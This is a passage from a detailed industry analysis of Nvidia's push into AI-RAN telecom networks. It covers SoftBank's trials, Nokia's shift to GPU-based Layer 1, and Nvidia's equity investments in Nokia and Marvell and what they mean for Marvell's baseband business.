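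An orchestrator works above these mechanisms and more slowly, deciding which jobs run on which servers and partitions. The best-known example is AITRAS, the AI-RAN system of the Japanese operator SoftBank. SoftBank's *Integration of External AI Workloads in AI-RAN* (2026) describes its control loop. The orchestrator monitors demand from the radio network and from SoftBank's own AI work, checks at intervals for free GPUs, and offers them to an outside broker that brings in other customers' jobs. It then records the new arrangement in a configuration file, and the servers adjust themselves to match. Radio and internal AI work take priority at busy hours. This kind of loop suits changes in demand between day and night, but it can't protect an individual slot, so it still needs a partition or a slot-level scheduler underneath.

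SoftBank also acknowledges that radio traffic and AI demand within one country tend to peak at the same hours. Spare capacity therefore appears mostly at night, when local customers need it least, so SoftBank wants outside work. Nvidia claims that sharing raises utilisation from 33% to almost 100%, but that figure doesn't measure what the additional hours are worth.

That claim comes from SoftBank's 2024 outdoor trial in Fujisawa, described in Nvidia's *AI-RAN Goes Live and Unlocks a New AI Opportunity for Telcos*. SoftBank wrote its own Layer 1 software using Aerial, Fujitsu supplied Layer 2, and the system connected 20 radio units and 100 phones. Each GH200 server could run 20 cells only when it did nothing else. Each cell reached 1.3 gigabits a second in ideal conditions and 816 megabits a second outdoors. SoftBank also ran AI and radio work together on the servers, with a fixed division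 of resources. The trial therefore did not show that a server could run 20 cells and a useful amount of AI at the same time, or that the division of resources could change with traffic.

Nvidia added a comparison in which its hardware used 40% less power than the best custom silicon. The comparison used a newer server that SoftBank had not used in Fujisawa, and cells with four antennas rather than 64. Nvidia did not name the competing product. The result may be right for that case, but it isn't a field measurement and doesn't cover massive MIMO.

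### From the data centre to the mast: ARC-Pro

Such servers suit a building that handles dozens of cells. In 2023 Nvidia estimated that a Grace Hopper server could carry 72 gigabits a second at 13 watts per gigabit, which comes to about 940 watts at full load. But most base stations have their baseband at the foot of the mast, where there is much less power and cooling. Nvidia's first AI-RAN computer, the Aerial RAN Computer-1, was another large machine. ABI Research's *NVIDIA Announces ARC-Compact After Falling on Deaf Ears* reported that network planners considered it expensive and power-hungry.

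Nvidia responded in May 2025 with ARC-Compact, a computer for a single cell site. It combined a 72-core Arm CPU with the L4, a small GPU that draws 72 watts. The GPU handled Layer 1 for carriers that alternate between uplink and downlink, including massive MIMO, while the CPU handled it for carriers with a separate frequency for each direction, which are usually narrower. Nvidia said its own tests showed that the machine carried about as much data per watt as traditional baseband equipment. Nokia received early units and tried its virtualised RAN software on them.

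ARC-Pro, a reference design that other manufacturers turn into products, followed in October 2025. The whole system draws roughly 300 watts, according to ABI Research's *NVIDIA Invests US$1 Billion in Nokia and Announces AI-RAN Partnership*, which took the figure from Nvidia's specifications. More than half of that goes to the GPU, an RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell that Nvidia rates at 165 watts. The GPU figure excludes the CPU, network card and cooling, so comparing it with the power of a complete baseband unit, as people sometimes do, is misleading.

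The GPU has 32 GB of memory, and MIG can divide it into at most two parts of 16 GB each. An operator that wants hard isolation between radio and AI work on ARC-Pro therefore has far fewer options than with seven slices. Software can share the GPU more finely, but this requires methods such as those from Rice, which are still prototypes.

Nvidia also changed its sales argument with ARC-Pro. It had led with the money operators could earn by selling spare computing capacity, but now it aimed to match purpose-built equipment on performance, power and total cost, wrote Stefan Pongratz of the research firm Dell'Oro in IEEE Techblog's *Dell’Oro*. Nokia likewise wanted the product to pay for itself as radio equipment, with any AI income as a bonus. Pongratz thought operators had little interest in paying more than $10,000 for a GPU per sector, the part of a site that faces one direction. He reported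 that Nvidia was signalling a price similar to ARC-Compact's for about twice the capacity.

Justifying a GPU on radio work alone is a more credible pitch, since it doesn't depend on customers who may never appear. It is also easier to check, because an operator can compare the GPU directly with the Marvell-based card it would replace.

### Nokia commits to the GPU

Nokia said in February 2024 that it would not adopt Nvidia's chips for Layer 1 for the time being, though it saw a use for Nvidia's Grace CPU in the higher layers. A trial with SoftBank in January 2025 divided the work the same way. SoftBank (2025) announced in March that AI and Nokia's radio software had run together on one server with a GPU. Nokia's Layer 1 ran on its own plug-in card and Layers 2 and 3 ran on Nvidia's CPU, which left the GPU free for AI. "Unfortunately Nokia does not yet support GPU acceleration," SoftBank's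 Ryuji Wakikawa said in The Mobile Network's *Advancing AI-RAN at Mobile World Congress 2025*.

The trial did demonstrate orchestration. AITRAS predicted radio demand using data from Nokia's network management system, such as the number of connected phones. SoftBank's *AITRAS Orchestrator* describes GPU capacity moving from radio to AI as phone users left, and back as they returned. But Nokia's Layer 1 ran on a separate card, so the radio had little use for the GPU, and The Mobile Network reported that the resource AITRAS divided between radio and AI was the CPU. SoftBank was in effect buying separate accelerators for radio and AI, and missing the saving that a shared GPU is supposed to bring.

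Nokia was then studying with the American operator T-Mobile whether it could run Layer 1 on a GPU, but it had made no product decision. Aji Ed, who headed Nokia's virtualised RAN partnerships, doubted that using a GPU for Layer 1 was essential. He said it would give "a bit more flexibility", but the business case depended mainly on the AI work, which the plug-in card already allowed. He also questioned whether Aerial could match existing products in beamforming, energy saving and carrier aggregation, which combines several frequency bands for one phone.

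Seven months later Nokia changed course. On 28 October 2025 it announced that Nvidia would invest $1 billion in newly issued shares, and that it would speed up work on 5G and 6G radio software for Nvidia's chips. The terms appear in Nokia's *Inside Information* (2025):

- Nvidia bought 166,389,351 shares at $6.01 each and became the owner of 2.90% of the company.
- Nokia's other shareholders had no right to buy in at the same price. The board said the partnership as a whole justified this.
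- Nokia would spend the money on the radio software, on networking products for data centres and on general corporate purposes.

The new shares were registered on 13 November, according to Nokia's *Directed share issuance to NVIDIA completed* (2025).

Nvidia's 2.9% stake is too small to give it control of Nokia. For the radio business, the stake mattered less than Nokia's accompanying commitment to build a base station that runs all of Layer 1 on ARC-Pro's GPU, with no separate accelerator. A spokesperson confirmed this design in The Mobile Network's *Nokia commits to full AI-RAN GPU play*. Dell would supply servers, and T-Mobile would run trials in 2026. Nokia expected the first commercial deployments in 2027 and large-scale availability in 2028.

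Nokia's release included no benchmark results to address Ed's earlier doubts. But Nokia now had a stronger financial reason to try something new, as the operating margin of its mobile networks business had fallen to 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, from 5.4% a year earlier, according to ABI Research. Nvidia gained a large vendor with an established sales channel, which Fujitsu could not offer on the same scale outside Japan.

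### The tests of early 2026

At Mobile World Congress, the industry's main trade show, which opened in Barcelona at the start of March 2026, Nokia announced tests with three operators. TahawulTech's *Nokia advances its AI-RAN strategy with Nvidia* and TelecomLead's *Nokia and NVIDIA Accelerate AI-RAN Commercialization* give the details:

| Operator | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US | Nokia massive MIMO radio at 3.7 GHz, one GH200 server, over the air at T-Mobile's test centre | Radio work ran alongside video streaming, generative AI queries and video captioning |
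| Indosat (Indonesia) | Nokia radio heads and GPU-accelerated radio software | A 5G call that completed its connection signalling, with AI on the same infrastructure |
| SoftBank | AITRAS linked to an AI platform from Nokia Bell Labs | Outside AI jobs ran on spare capacity |

These functional tests checked whether the system worked at all. Nokia had made considerable progress since January 2025, when its Layer 1 could not run on a GPU, and T-Mobile's use of a massive MIMO radio made its test the most demanding for the radio software. But neither account gives data speeds, missed deadlines, power use or the number of phones. T-Mobile's test also ran on a GH200, a data-centre server with much more computing power than ARC-Pro, so it is better evidence for Nokia's software than for the product Nokia planned to sell. Results like these can't establish that AI-RAN is ready for real-world deployment,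 although TahawulTech reported Nokia's view that they did. At the same event, Pallavi Mahajan, Nokia's chief technology and AI officer, gave a more cautious timetable, with the first commercial trial in 2026 and the first commercial release in 2027.

None of the three tests measured whether AI improved the radio link. In earlier work with its own Layer 1 software, SoftBank reported a 20% performance gain over the air when AI filled in missing channel estimates, and a 9% gain from AI scheduling in a simulator.

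In a separate outdoor trial at Nvidia's campus in California, SoftBank ran all of Layer 1 on GPUs and sent 16 streams at once to several users. Throughput was about three times that of a conventional set-up with four streams, according to TeckNexus' *SoftBank and NVIDIA AI-RAN*. The result shows that GPUs can handle heavy massive MIMO work, but the trial didn't compare them with custom silicon sending 16 streams, so it doesn't establish that GPUs do this work better.

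### Why this threatened Marvell

Until then, Nokia had accelerated Layer 1 with the Arm-based chips from its 2020 agreement with Marvell, according to The Mobile Network's report on the October announcement. In the new design, the GPU does the Layer 1 processing and Nvidia's network card handles the fronthaul, so these base stations don't need a Marvell baseband chip.

The threat also went beyond virtualised networks. Nokia planned to offer ARC-Pro's technology both in standard servers and as a card that fits an empty slot in an existing AirScale base station. Pongratz expected the card to have the larger effect at first, because it lets operators keep the equipment they have. Nokia had more than a million base stations in the field. Marvell's chips were strongest in this purpose-built equipment, which the earlier shift to Intel-based servers had mostly not affected at Nokia.

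Nokia did not plan to drop Marvell immediately. Mahajan said that Nokia had built a software layer that hides the differences between chips, so the same radio software could run on Marvell's processors, Intel-type servers or GPUs. Nokia therefore had no technical need to abandon Marvell. In the longer term, though, the same layer makes Marvell easier to replace, because the cost of rewriting years of Layer 1 code is one of the strongest reasons to stay with a baseband supplier. How much easier is uncertain, because Layer 1 code still needs tuning for each chip.

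ABI Research thought it unlikely that Nokia would abandon ReefShark while the future of AI-RAN was so uncertain, but expected Nokia to invest less in it. That would make a successor chip harder to fund, even if Nokia kept ordering current models. Massive MIMO processing may be the first to move to GPUs. IEEE Techblog suggested that Nokia could make this change despite its contracts with Marvell, which run into the mid-2030s. Those contracts protect Marvell only to the extent that they guarantee order volumes, and neither company has published such a guarantee.

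By early 2026, both of Marvell's large radio customers, Nokia and Samsung, were working with Nvidia, so Samsung offered Marvell little protection against losing business at Nokia. Samsung had already tested its virtualised RAN software with Nvidia's L4 GPU and was evaluating the Grace CPU, though mainly to speed up AI algorithms and not to replace its whole Layer 1.

Marvell still had its business in radio units, which Aerial does not cover, and in the transport chips in Nokia's existing equipment. It also had time, since Nokia did not expect the GPU product to be available at large scale until 2028. But a custom chip usually takes several years to go from design to deployment, so Marvell and Nokia had to decide whether to pay for the next baseband generation well before they could know how many base stations would still need it.

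## What Nvidia and Marvell announced on 31 March 2026

Nvidia and Marvell announced their partnership in a joint press release, which Marvell (2026) attached to a securities filing. The release deals mainly with custom AI chips for data centres, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026) described Marvell's custom-chip unit as the partnership's first focus. In the announcement, the companies named none of Marvell's radio products and did not say whether Marvell would design another generation of baseband chips.

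For data centres, the companies set out who would supply what:

| Supplier | Contribution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Custom XPUs | AI processors that Marvell designs for a particular customer |
| Marvell | Networking compatible with NVLink Fusion | Connects processors within a rack |
| Nvidia | Vera CPU | General-purpose server processor |
| Nvidia | ConnectX network cards | Connect a server to the data-centre network |
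| Nvidia | BlueField processors | Take networking, storage and security work off the CPU |
| Nvidia | NVLink | Nvidia's own high-speed link between processors |
| Nvidia | Spectrum-X switches | Pass traffic between servers and racks |
| Nvidia | Rack-scale AI computing | Complete racks of Nvidia's AI processors |

### The telecom wording

The release mentions telecom twice, apart from a standard company description. The opening sentence is about connecting Marvell to Nvidia's "AI factory and AI-RAN ecosystem" through NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' chips to its own inside a rack. An AI factory is Nvidia's term for a data centre built to train and run AI models. Later, the companies wrote that they would "transform the world's telecommunication network into AI infrastructure", using Aerial for 5G and 6G. The same sentence then gives a second aim, better networking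 for AI, and its wording links the optical technology to that aim.

The release gives few details about telecom. The two companies intend to work together on it using Aerial, which is Nvidia's product, but the sentence about this work does not say what Marvell will do. The release gives no launch date, customer or revenue figure for telecom, and it does not mention Marvell's OCTEON chips. The executives' quotations do not mention telecom either. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of AI factories and demand for running AI models, and Matt Murphy of Marvell spoke of optical links, custom silicon and connectivity.

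Nokia's announcement with Nvidia five months earlier had been much more specific, naming a computer (ARC-Pro), an operator to test it and a year for the trials. The March release gave outsiders almost nothing to check about telecom. Nvidia and Marvell may still have had a telecom plan, since a release written largely for investors would naturally lead with Marvell's biggest business.

### What Nvidia bought

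Nvidia paid the $2 billion in cash for 2,000,000 preferred shares, according to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), the securities filing that accompanied the release. Nvidia can convert them into at most 21,778,000 ordinary shares, at about $91.84 each, once any antitrust waiting period has ended. That maximum is about 2.4% of the share count Marvell later forecast for the following quarter, close to Nvidia's 2.9% stake in Nokia.

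Nvidia votes alongside the ordinary shareholders, except in the election of directors. It has no right to make Marvell buy the shares back. Marvell needs Nvidia's consent to change the terms of the preferred shares, but the terms Marvell described don't give Nvidia a say over which chips Marvell develops or cancels.

Marvell did not say in the filing or the release how it would use Nvidia's $2 billion. Nokia, by contrast, had said it would spend part of Nvidia's investment on radio software. Marvell's own text in the filing covers only the shares, and AI-RAN appears only in the attached release. Marvell also did not use the form's item for reporting material agreements outside the ordinary course of business. The companies may well have signed a development contract that they considered routine, but none was attached to the filing.

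### How NVLink Fusion works

NVLink connects processors closely enough for them to work together on one AI model. Engineers call this scale-up networking, which IEEE Techblog defines as connecting components within a rack rather than between racks.

Large models need a fast link because they don't fit on one processor. A common solution is to split each layer of the model across several processors. Each processor computes a partial result, and they have to add these results together before any of them can continue. Suppose that the partial result for one token (a word or piece of a word) consists of 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, that the processors handle 1,000 tokens at once, and that the model has 100 layers with two such additions per layer. These are invented but realistic figures. Each processor then has to send roughly

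$$16{,}384 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 \times 200 \approx 6.6 \text{ GB}$$

on every pass through the model. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs, NVLink carries 900 GB a second in each direction, so this takes about 7 milliseconds. Over a 400-gigabit network card it would take about 130 milliseconds, and the processors would spend most of their time waiting.

NVLink Fusion lets a customer put a custom processor, or XPU, in the rack. The customer decides what the XPU should do well, and a company such as Marvell designs it with an NVLink interface. The XPU then connects to what Counterpoint Research's *Beyond NVLink Fusion* (2026) called "the same high-speed fabric" as Nvidia's own processors. The customer can keep Nvidia's CPUs, switches and racks and replace only some of the GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests 2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership* pointed out that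 every NVLink Fusion platform needs at least one Nvidia component. Nvidia therefore earns something even when a customer chooses a Marvell-designed chip over a GPU.

The NVLink Fusion part of the partnership dates from 2025, when Nvidia launched the programme and listed Marvell among the companies offering design services for it. In Marvell's announcement, an Nvidia director said the programme would help hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, build AI factories with millions of GPUs.

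### NVLink Fusion at a cell site

Cell sites have nothing like the racks Nvidia designed NVLink Fusion for. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts. ARC-Pro draws about 300 watts and has one GPU, so an XPU would have no group of GPUs to join.

The radio work doesn't need the capacity either. Aerial's full uplink grid for a 100 MHz cell with 16 antenna ports takes about 2.9 MB per time slot. Even if phones transmitted in all 2,000 time slots each second, the total would be 5.9 GB a second. PCIe 5.0, the ordinary connection for plug-in cards in a server, carries about 63 GB a second in each direction through a full-size connector, enough for ten such cells.

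Shared memory is a better reason to use an NVLink-type connection. If two chips can read each other's memory directly, they avoid the copying that can slow look-aside acceleration. Nvidia already uses a short-range version of NVLink to join the CPU and GPU inside the GH200, the module in SoftBank's and T-Mobile's trials. In principle, Marvell could give a baseband chip the same kind of interface and place it beside a GPU on one circuit board, without a rack.

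That is an inference from how the technology works, and neither company described such a chip in the release. The claim that NVLink Fusion connects Marvell to the AI-RAN ecosystem may refer to a design like this, but it is more likely a loose description of the whole partnership, since the companies also called NVLink Fusion a "rack-scale platform".

### AI data centres run by operators

TelecomTV's *Nvidia bolsters AI infrastructure pitch with $2bn stake in Marvell* distinguished two ways to turn a telecom network into AI infrastructure. An operator can build an AI factory and sell computing to businesses and governments, or it can put AI computers at or near its cell sites. TelecomTV linked Marvell's optical technology to the AI factories and Aerial to the cell sites.

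An operator's AI factory is a data centre like any other, so everything in the table of contributions could go into one. Most operators are still unlikely to buy custom XPUs, and would more probably buy standard Nvidia GPUs. They need too few chips to spread the design cost over, which is also why custom baseband chips became hard to pay for. If an XPU costs $500 million to design (another invented figure), the design adds $500 to the cost of each chip for a cloud company that needs a million, and $25,000 for an operator that needs 20,000. Murphy described NVLink Fusion as giving hyperscalers more choice, and said new custom designs typically take about two years to bring in revenue.

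Marvell's optical parts have a better chance, because an operator can buy them without paying for its own design. Many use silicon photonics, which means building the components that guide and modulate light on a silicon chip. A modulator changes a beam of light to represent bits, the light travels through a fibre, and a detector at the other end turns it back into an electrical signal. At very high speeds, electrical signals in copper fade within a few metres, so data-centre designers want to convert them to light as close to the processor as possible.

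Murphy described products for several distances on Marvell's earnings call of 27 May 2026, which Benzinga's *Full Transcript* reproduces:

| Distance | Marvell's product | What Murphy said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Between processors and switches that work as one system | Optical engines in or near the processor's package | About $300 million of revenue expected in fiscal 2028 |
| 2 to 20 km, between buildings on a campus | "Coherent-lite" components, a lower-power version of long-distance optics | First generation already shipping, at 1.6 terabits a second |
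| Between data centres | Plug-in optical modules | About $500 million of revenue in fiscal 2026, with all five major US hyperscalers as customers |

Telecom operators also run fibre between buildings and cities, so the plug-in modules could link their data centres too. The campus products cover about the same range as fronthaul, but a single mast would use only a small part of a 1.6-terabit-a-second link. With all 16 ports and no compression, one cell produces about 47 gigabits a second, so the link would carry roughly 34 cells. That could suit an operator that brings the signals of many masts to one building, although Murphy presented the products for data-centre campuses and did not mention fronthaul.

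An operator that buys these parts for an AI factory is buying what a cloud company buys. Marvell could gain a customer, and the operator a new business, without any change to the radio network. The data-centre route is therefore the easier of the two, and sales there would not be evidence for AI-RAN.

### Computers at or near cell sites

The March release left Marvell's role at the cell site unclear, because Aerial already does on a GPU much of what an OCTEON Fusion chip does. Murphy first explained that role on the May call. He named AI-RAN as one of three pillars of the partnership, alongside optics and NVLink Fusion, and said that Marvell would "enhance its existing Octeon base station processors to work directly with Nvidia GPUs". Operators could then run 5G and 6G radio work and AI applications on the same hardware at the same time.

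So Marvell intended its base-station chips to be used alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Murphy also listed AI-RAN separately from NVLink Fusion, which makes it less likely that the radio plan depends on NVLink. But he did not say how the chips would connect, whether "enhance" meant a new chip or new software for current ones, or when customers could buy the result.

He also left open which chip would do Layer 1, and for Marvell's baseband business this matters most. His description could fit at least three designs:

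| Design | Marvell's chip | Nvidia's GPU | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accelerators | The distributed unit's share of Layer 1 | AI work | SoftBank's January 2025 trial, with Nokia's Layer 1 on a plug-in card |
| Divided Layer 1 | Standard tasks such as error correction | Channel estimation, equalisation and AI work | Look-aside acceleration |
| GPU baseband | Transport between the base station and the rest of the network | The distributed unit's share of Layer 1, and AI work | Nokia's design for ARC-Pro |

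With separate accelerators, Marvell would keep its baseband business and could sell it as AI-RAN, but the operator would have to pay for two accelerators. Dividing Layer 1 between two chips would save the GPU some work that fixed circuits do more efficiently, but it would require moving data between the chips within each slot. If the GPU did all of the distributed unit's Layer 1 work, Marvell would lose the baseband processing.

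The companies' statements suggest different roles for Marvell in Layer 1. In March they named Aerial as the platform, which normally runs Layer 1 on the GPU and is therefore consistent with a GPU baseband. In May Murphy spoke of base-station processors, which sounds more like OCTEON Fusion and a continuing role for Marvell in Layer 1. But Marvell's transport chips also sit in base stations and carry the OCTEON name, so he may have meant those.

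### How much telecom counted in May

Murphy's emphasis varied with the audience. In the letter to shareholders that opens Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), dated 13 May, he described the Nvidia partnership in terms of custom silicon, networking and optical links for AI, and did not mention telecom or AI-RAN. He listed Cavium, the source of the OCTEON chips, as an acquisition "in compute". On a long call with analysts two weeks later, he described AI-RAN as a pillar of the partnership but gave it only a few sentences, and none of the analysts asked about it.

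That month Nvidia introduced a reporting category called Edge Computing, which covers AI-RAN base stations together with PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It put AI factories "across industries and countries" in part of its data-centre business. An operator's AI factory would presumably count there, so Nvidia's accounts separate the two telecom routes much as TelecomTV did. On 20 May Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres. That leaves at most $6.4 billion for Edge Computing, and AI-RAN was probably a very small part of it, as Nokia did not expect its first commercial deployments until 2027.

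Marvell's forecasts are more informative, because Murphy updated them on the same call. He raised the forecast for data centre revenue growth to about 50% in fiscal 2027 and 55% in fiscal 2028. He kept the forecast for "communications and other", which includes carrier chips, at about 10% growth in fiscal 2027 and a low single-digit percentage the following year. Quarterly sales in this category had risen 29% year on year to $585 million, but Murphy said that customers had largely worked through their excess inventory and that growth would now follow the underlying markets.

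The category brought in about $2.1 billion in fiscal 2026, so 10% growth would take it to about $2.3 billion. Growth of 3% the following year would add roughly $70 million across carrier, office, industrial and consumer products, while Murphy expected Marvell's total revenue to rise by about $5 billion that year. AI-RAN sales could be larger than $70 million if other products in the category declined, or if Marvell counted some AI-RAN sales under data centres. Still, the unchanged forecast suggests that Marvell did not expect the Nvidia partnership to bring in much extra telecom revenue before early 2028.

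## How the telecom press and analysts read the deal

Ray Le Maistre, editorial director of the industry news site TelecomTV, wrote of the deal that Nvidia had "continued to spread its sphere of influence in the telecom tech sector".

Le Maistre argued that Nvidia's dominance in AI infrastructure makes buyers worry about lock-in, where changing supplier becomes very expensive. Nvidia can ease that worry by letting customers mix in chips from other companies, including rivals such as Marvell. It then keeps business it might have lost and looks like an open supplier. But he expected Nvidia always to want the "driving seat" in the supply chain.

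### Why Nvidia would help a rival

Offering this choice can cost Nvidia sales of its own GPUs. Suppose that $L$ customers would otherwise have built AI racks with no Nvidia parts at all, and that NVLink Fusion persuades them to put custom chips in Nvidia racks instead. Another $S$ customers would have bought Nvidia's GPUs, but now choose custom chips too. If Nvidia earns $g$ on the GPUs in a rack and $r$ on everything else in it, opening the rack pays when

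$$L\,r > S\,g.$$

If, for illustration, Nvidia earned $3 million per customer on GPUs and $1 million on the rest, keeping ten customers who would otherwise have left would make up for three who drop the GPUs, but not for four. The strategy therefore makes most sense if many large buyers were going to leave anyway. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Nvidia bets $2 billion on Marvell as rising AI adoption fuels competition* (2026), described the deal in similar terms, saying that some companies were choosing custom processors over Nvidia's expensive ones and that Nvidia wanted to remain central.

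Requiring an Nvidia part in each NVLink Fusion system helps to secure this position. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* reported that Nvidia also decides which partners can license the link, and called the result "soft ecosystem lock-in". The Next Web (2026) pointed out the irony that cloud companies commission custom chips to depend less on Nvidia but would still pay Nvidia for every rack.

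Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, came to a similar conclusion in Network World's *With new Marvell deal, Nvidia is chasing the AI control layer* (2026). He expected companies to use several kinds of AI chip whatever Nvidia did, so the valuable position would be controlling the link and software that join them. He thought the move was smart and would also improve performance for Nvidia's customers. Counterpoint Research was also fairly positive, describing NVLink Fusion as a standard way to bring partners' chips into Nvidia's AI factories. These readings are compatible, because a buyer can have a wider choice of chips and still depend on Nvidia for the part that connects them.

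This argument is about data centres and applies only partly to radio networks. Nvidia is a newcomer to radio, with very small sales, and a cell site has no rack of processors for NVLink Fusion to connect. If operators become dependent on Nvidia in their radio networks, it will probably be through software.

### Telecom in the wider coverage

General technology outlets gave telecom little space. TechRadar covered silicon photonics and the plan for telecom networks in a single sentence, and Tom's Hardware mentioned AI-RAN at the end of a sentence that began with silicon photonics. The companies' own press release gave telecom roughly as little attention. Computer Weekly went further and compared the deal with Nvidia's arrangement with Nokia.

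At least one financial analyst gave AI-RAN some weight. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan called the deal "a material escalation" of a partnership that had been limited in scope, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Makes Equity Investment In Marvell Technology, Deepens NVLink Fusion Partnership*. His reasons included the $2 billion investment and the expansion into silicon photonics and AI-RAN. This is a fair description of what the companies announced, but not a forecast of radio sales. Two months later, Marvell kept the same forecast for the category that includes carrier chips.

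In Network World's coverage, Yaz Palanichamy of Info-Tech Research Group expected the partnership to speed up AI-RAN and improve inference (running trained AI models) close to users. Kimball saw Nvidia planning "a more distributed AI fabric that extends into carrier networks", in which the network does part of the computing as well as carrying data. He said this could matter for applications that need fast responses if telecom networks do evolve this way. Neither analyst offered evidence that operators wanted to buy such a network.

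Ronnie Vasishta, who runs Nvidia's telecom business, promised operators "top line growth" as well as gains in productivity and network operations, in Developing Telecoms' *AI factories, AI-RAN and new revenue streams* (2026). But to sell computing from GPUs at cell sites, an operator has to measure what each customer uses, bill for it, guarantee a level of service and connect its systems to the customer's software. Cloud companies already do this at a large scale, while an operator would have to build these capabilities or pay someone else to. Any estimate of the new revenue should account for that cost.

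IEEE Techblog paid more attention to chips inside base stations. It set the Marvell deal beside the strategies of the three large equipment makers outside China, which differ a great deal:

| Equipment maker | Main approach | Use for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | Its own custom silicon, plus software for standard servers | Possible CPU supplier for the server software |
| Nokia | Moving from custom Marvell silicon towards general-purpose hardware | GPUs for Layer 1 |
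| Samsung | Virtualised RAN first, mainly on Intel processors | Possible CPU supplier, and GPUs for some AI algorithms |

Only Nokia had committed to the change that would make Nvidia central to the baseband. Michael Begley, Ericsson's head of RAN computing, argued that 30 years of improving its own chips gave Ericsson a cost advantage that a company starting from scratch couldn't match. Ericsson was keeping its own silicon, but it was also preparing its server software, which it had optimised for Intel, to run on processors from AMD and Nvidia. The company presented this as a response to customers' different needs, while industry observers saw it as a hedge.

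### What the investments give Nvidia

The number of investments is good evidence for Le Maistre's reading. Nvidia put money into at least eight companies in 2025 and early 2026, by the combined counts of TelecomTV and The Next Web:

| Company | Investment | Business | Link with radio networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $5 billion | Processors | Main processor supplier for Samsung's virtualised RAN |
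| Marvell | $2 billion | Custom, network and optical chips | Baseband, radio-unit and transport chips |
| Lumentum | $2 billion | Optical components | No direct role in the baseband |
| Coherent | $2 billion | Optical components | No direct role in the baseband |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion | AI data centres | None |
| Nebius | $2 billion | AI data centres and cloud services | None |
| Synopsys | $2 billion | Software for designing chips | None |
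| Nokia | $1 billion | Telecom equipment | Base stations |

The total is $18 billion, about 14% of Nvidia's $130.4 billion operating profit for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. The stake in Marvell cost less than six days of that profit.

Light Reading listed five notable Layer 1 chip sellers outside China, including Nvidia, which now owned shares in two of the others, Intel and Marvell. It also owned shares in Nokia, the equipment maker that buys most from Marvell. On paper, these stakes gave Nvidia an interest in several competing ways to build a base station. The Intel investment was the largest, but radio can't have been its main purpose. According to Network World, it was meant to connect Intel's server processors to Nvidia's chips through NVLink. Nokia and Marvell, the two companies besides Intel with a direct part in base stations, accounted for $3 billion of the $18 billion,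 and most of Marvell's business is outside base stations.

The terms of the Marvell stake also give Nvidia little formal power. Its preferred shares convert into only about 2.4% of the company and carry no vote on directors. Nvidia receives dividends on the same basis as ordinary shareholders. If it sells the preferred shares to an unrelated buyer, they become ordinary shares with no special rights. Marvell's *8-K* (2026) on the annual meeting of 25 June confirms that the preferred shares carried votes as if Nvidia had already converted them, so its stake could decide only a very close vote.

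Nvidia can influence Marvell in ways other than shareholder votes. Marvell had $2.64 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of the quarter before the deal, according to IEEE Techblog, and Nvidia's investment increased that by about three-quarters. But Marvell doesn't have to pay the money back, so Nvidia can't threaten to withdraw it. The NVLink Fusion programme gives Nvidia more lasting leverage, because MediaTek and Alchip also design custom chips under it and Nvidia can recommend them to customers instead of Marvell.

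Marvell's conduct since then is better evidence than the terms, and it doesn't look like Nvidia controls the company. Marvell has been free to deepen its ties with Google, one of Nvidia's strongest rivals. On 29 July 2026, four months after taking Nvidia's money, Marvell signed an agreement to develop custom chips for Google, including processors for running AI models. These chips belong to the family around Google's TPU, which competes directly with Nvidia's GPUs. In August Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each, 2.7 times as many shares as Nvidia can get. Google would have to pay about $12.2 billion to buy them all, and it may never do so.

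Nvidia may have wanted influence, but it may also have invested to make money from a supplier whose sales were growing with Nvidia's own market. Its $2 billion stake converts at about $91.84 a share and would be worth about $4.5 billion at the price in Google's warrant.

### UALink, the rival standard

Marvell also backs Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), a specification for connecting AI processors within a rack. A consortium develops it, and its supporters include AMD, Broadcom, Intel and Meta. IEEE Techblog described UALink's aim as reducing Nvidia's power by giving data-centre owners an alternative to NVLink. Owners who can buy compatible parts from many companies have much more room to bargain over price than those who build only on NVLink.

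Marvell belongs to both camps, which counts against a strong version of the influence claim. It can design an NVLink chip for one customer and a UALink chip for another, and earn money from both. But this protects Marvell more than its customers. A customer that has filled a data centre with NVLink racks gains nothing from Marvell's UALink membership unless it is willing to build its next racks differently. UALink also doesn't support Nvidia's chips, as Kimball noted, so a customer that wants some Nvidia GPUs in the same rack can't use it to connect them. Nvidia had also invested in Intel, another UALink supporter, so support for the rival standard evidently didn't deter Nvidia from investing.

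The contest between the two standards hardly matters for radio networks, because both are for racks. An operator that wants to avoid depending on one chipmaker at its cell sites needs baseband software that runs on several companies' chips.

### Dependence through software

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and Aerial is built on it. An equipment maker that writes its Layer 1 as CUDA programs would have to rewrite and retest much of the code to move it to a Marvell or AMD chip. That gives Nvidia some room to raise prices, since the customer will stay as long as the increase is less than the cost of switching.

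Nvidia has less room to raise prices for large customers, because they can spread the cost of switching over more base stations. Suppose that rewriting and testing Layer 1 costs $200 million (an invented figure). A company that expects to sell a million base stations would spend $200 on each, so a modest price rise by Nvidia would justify switching. For a company that expects to sell 20,000, the cost is $10,000 each, as much as the GPU might cost. Small equipment makers, and operators that write their own software as SoftBank does, would therefore be easier to lock in than Nokia.

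Nokia's software layer for switching between chips gives it a second protection, but only while Nokia maintains good versions of its radio code for the other chips. If it stopped paying for custom silicon and stopped updating those versions, the cost of leaving Nvidia would rise every year, even if its contract and Nvidia's shareholding stayed the same. Le Maistre's concern is most persuasive here, but the risk is still hypothetical. In March 2026 no operator had a large commercial network running Nokia's software on GPUs, so almost no one could be locked in yet.

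### A small market for Nvidia

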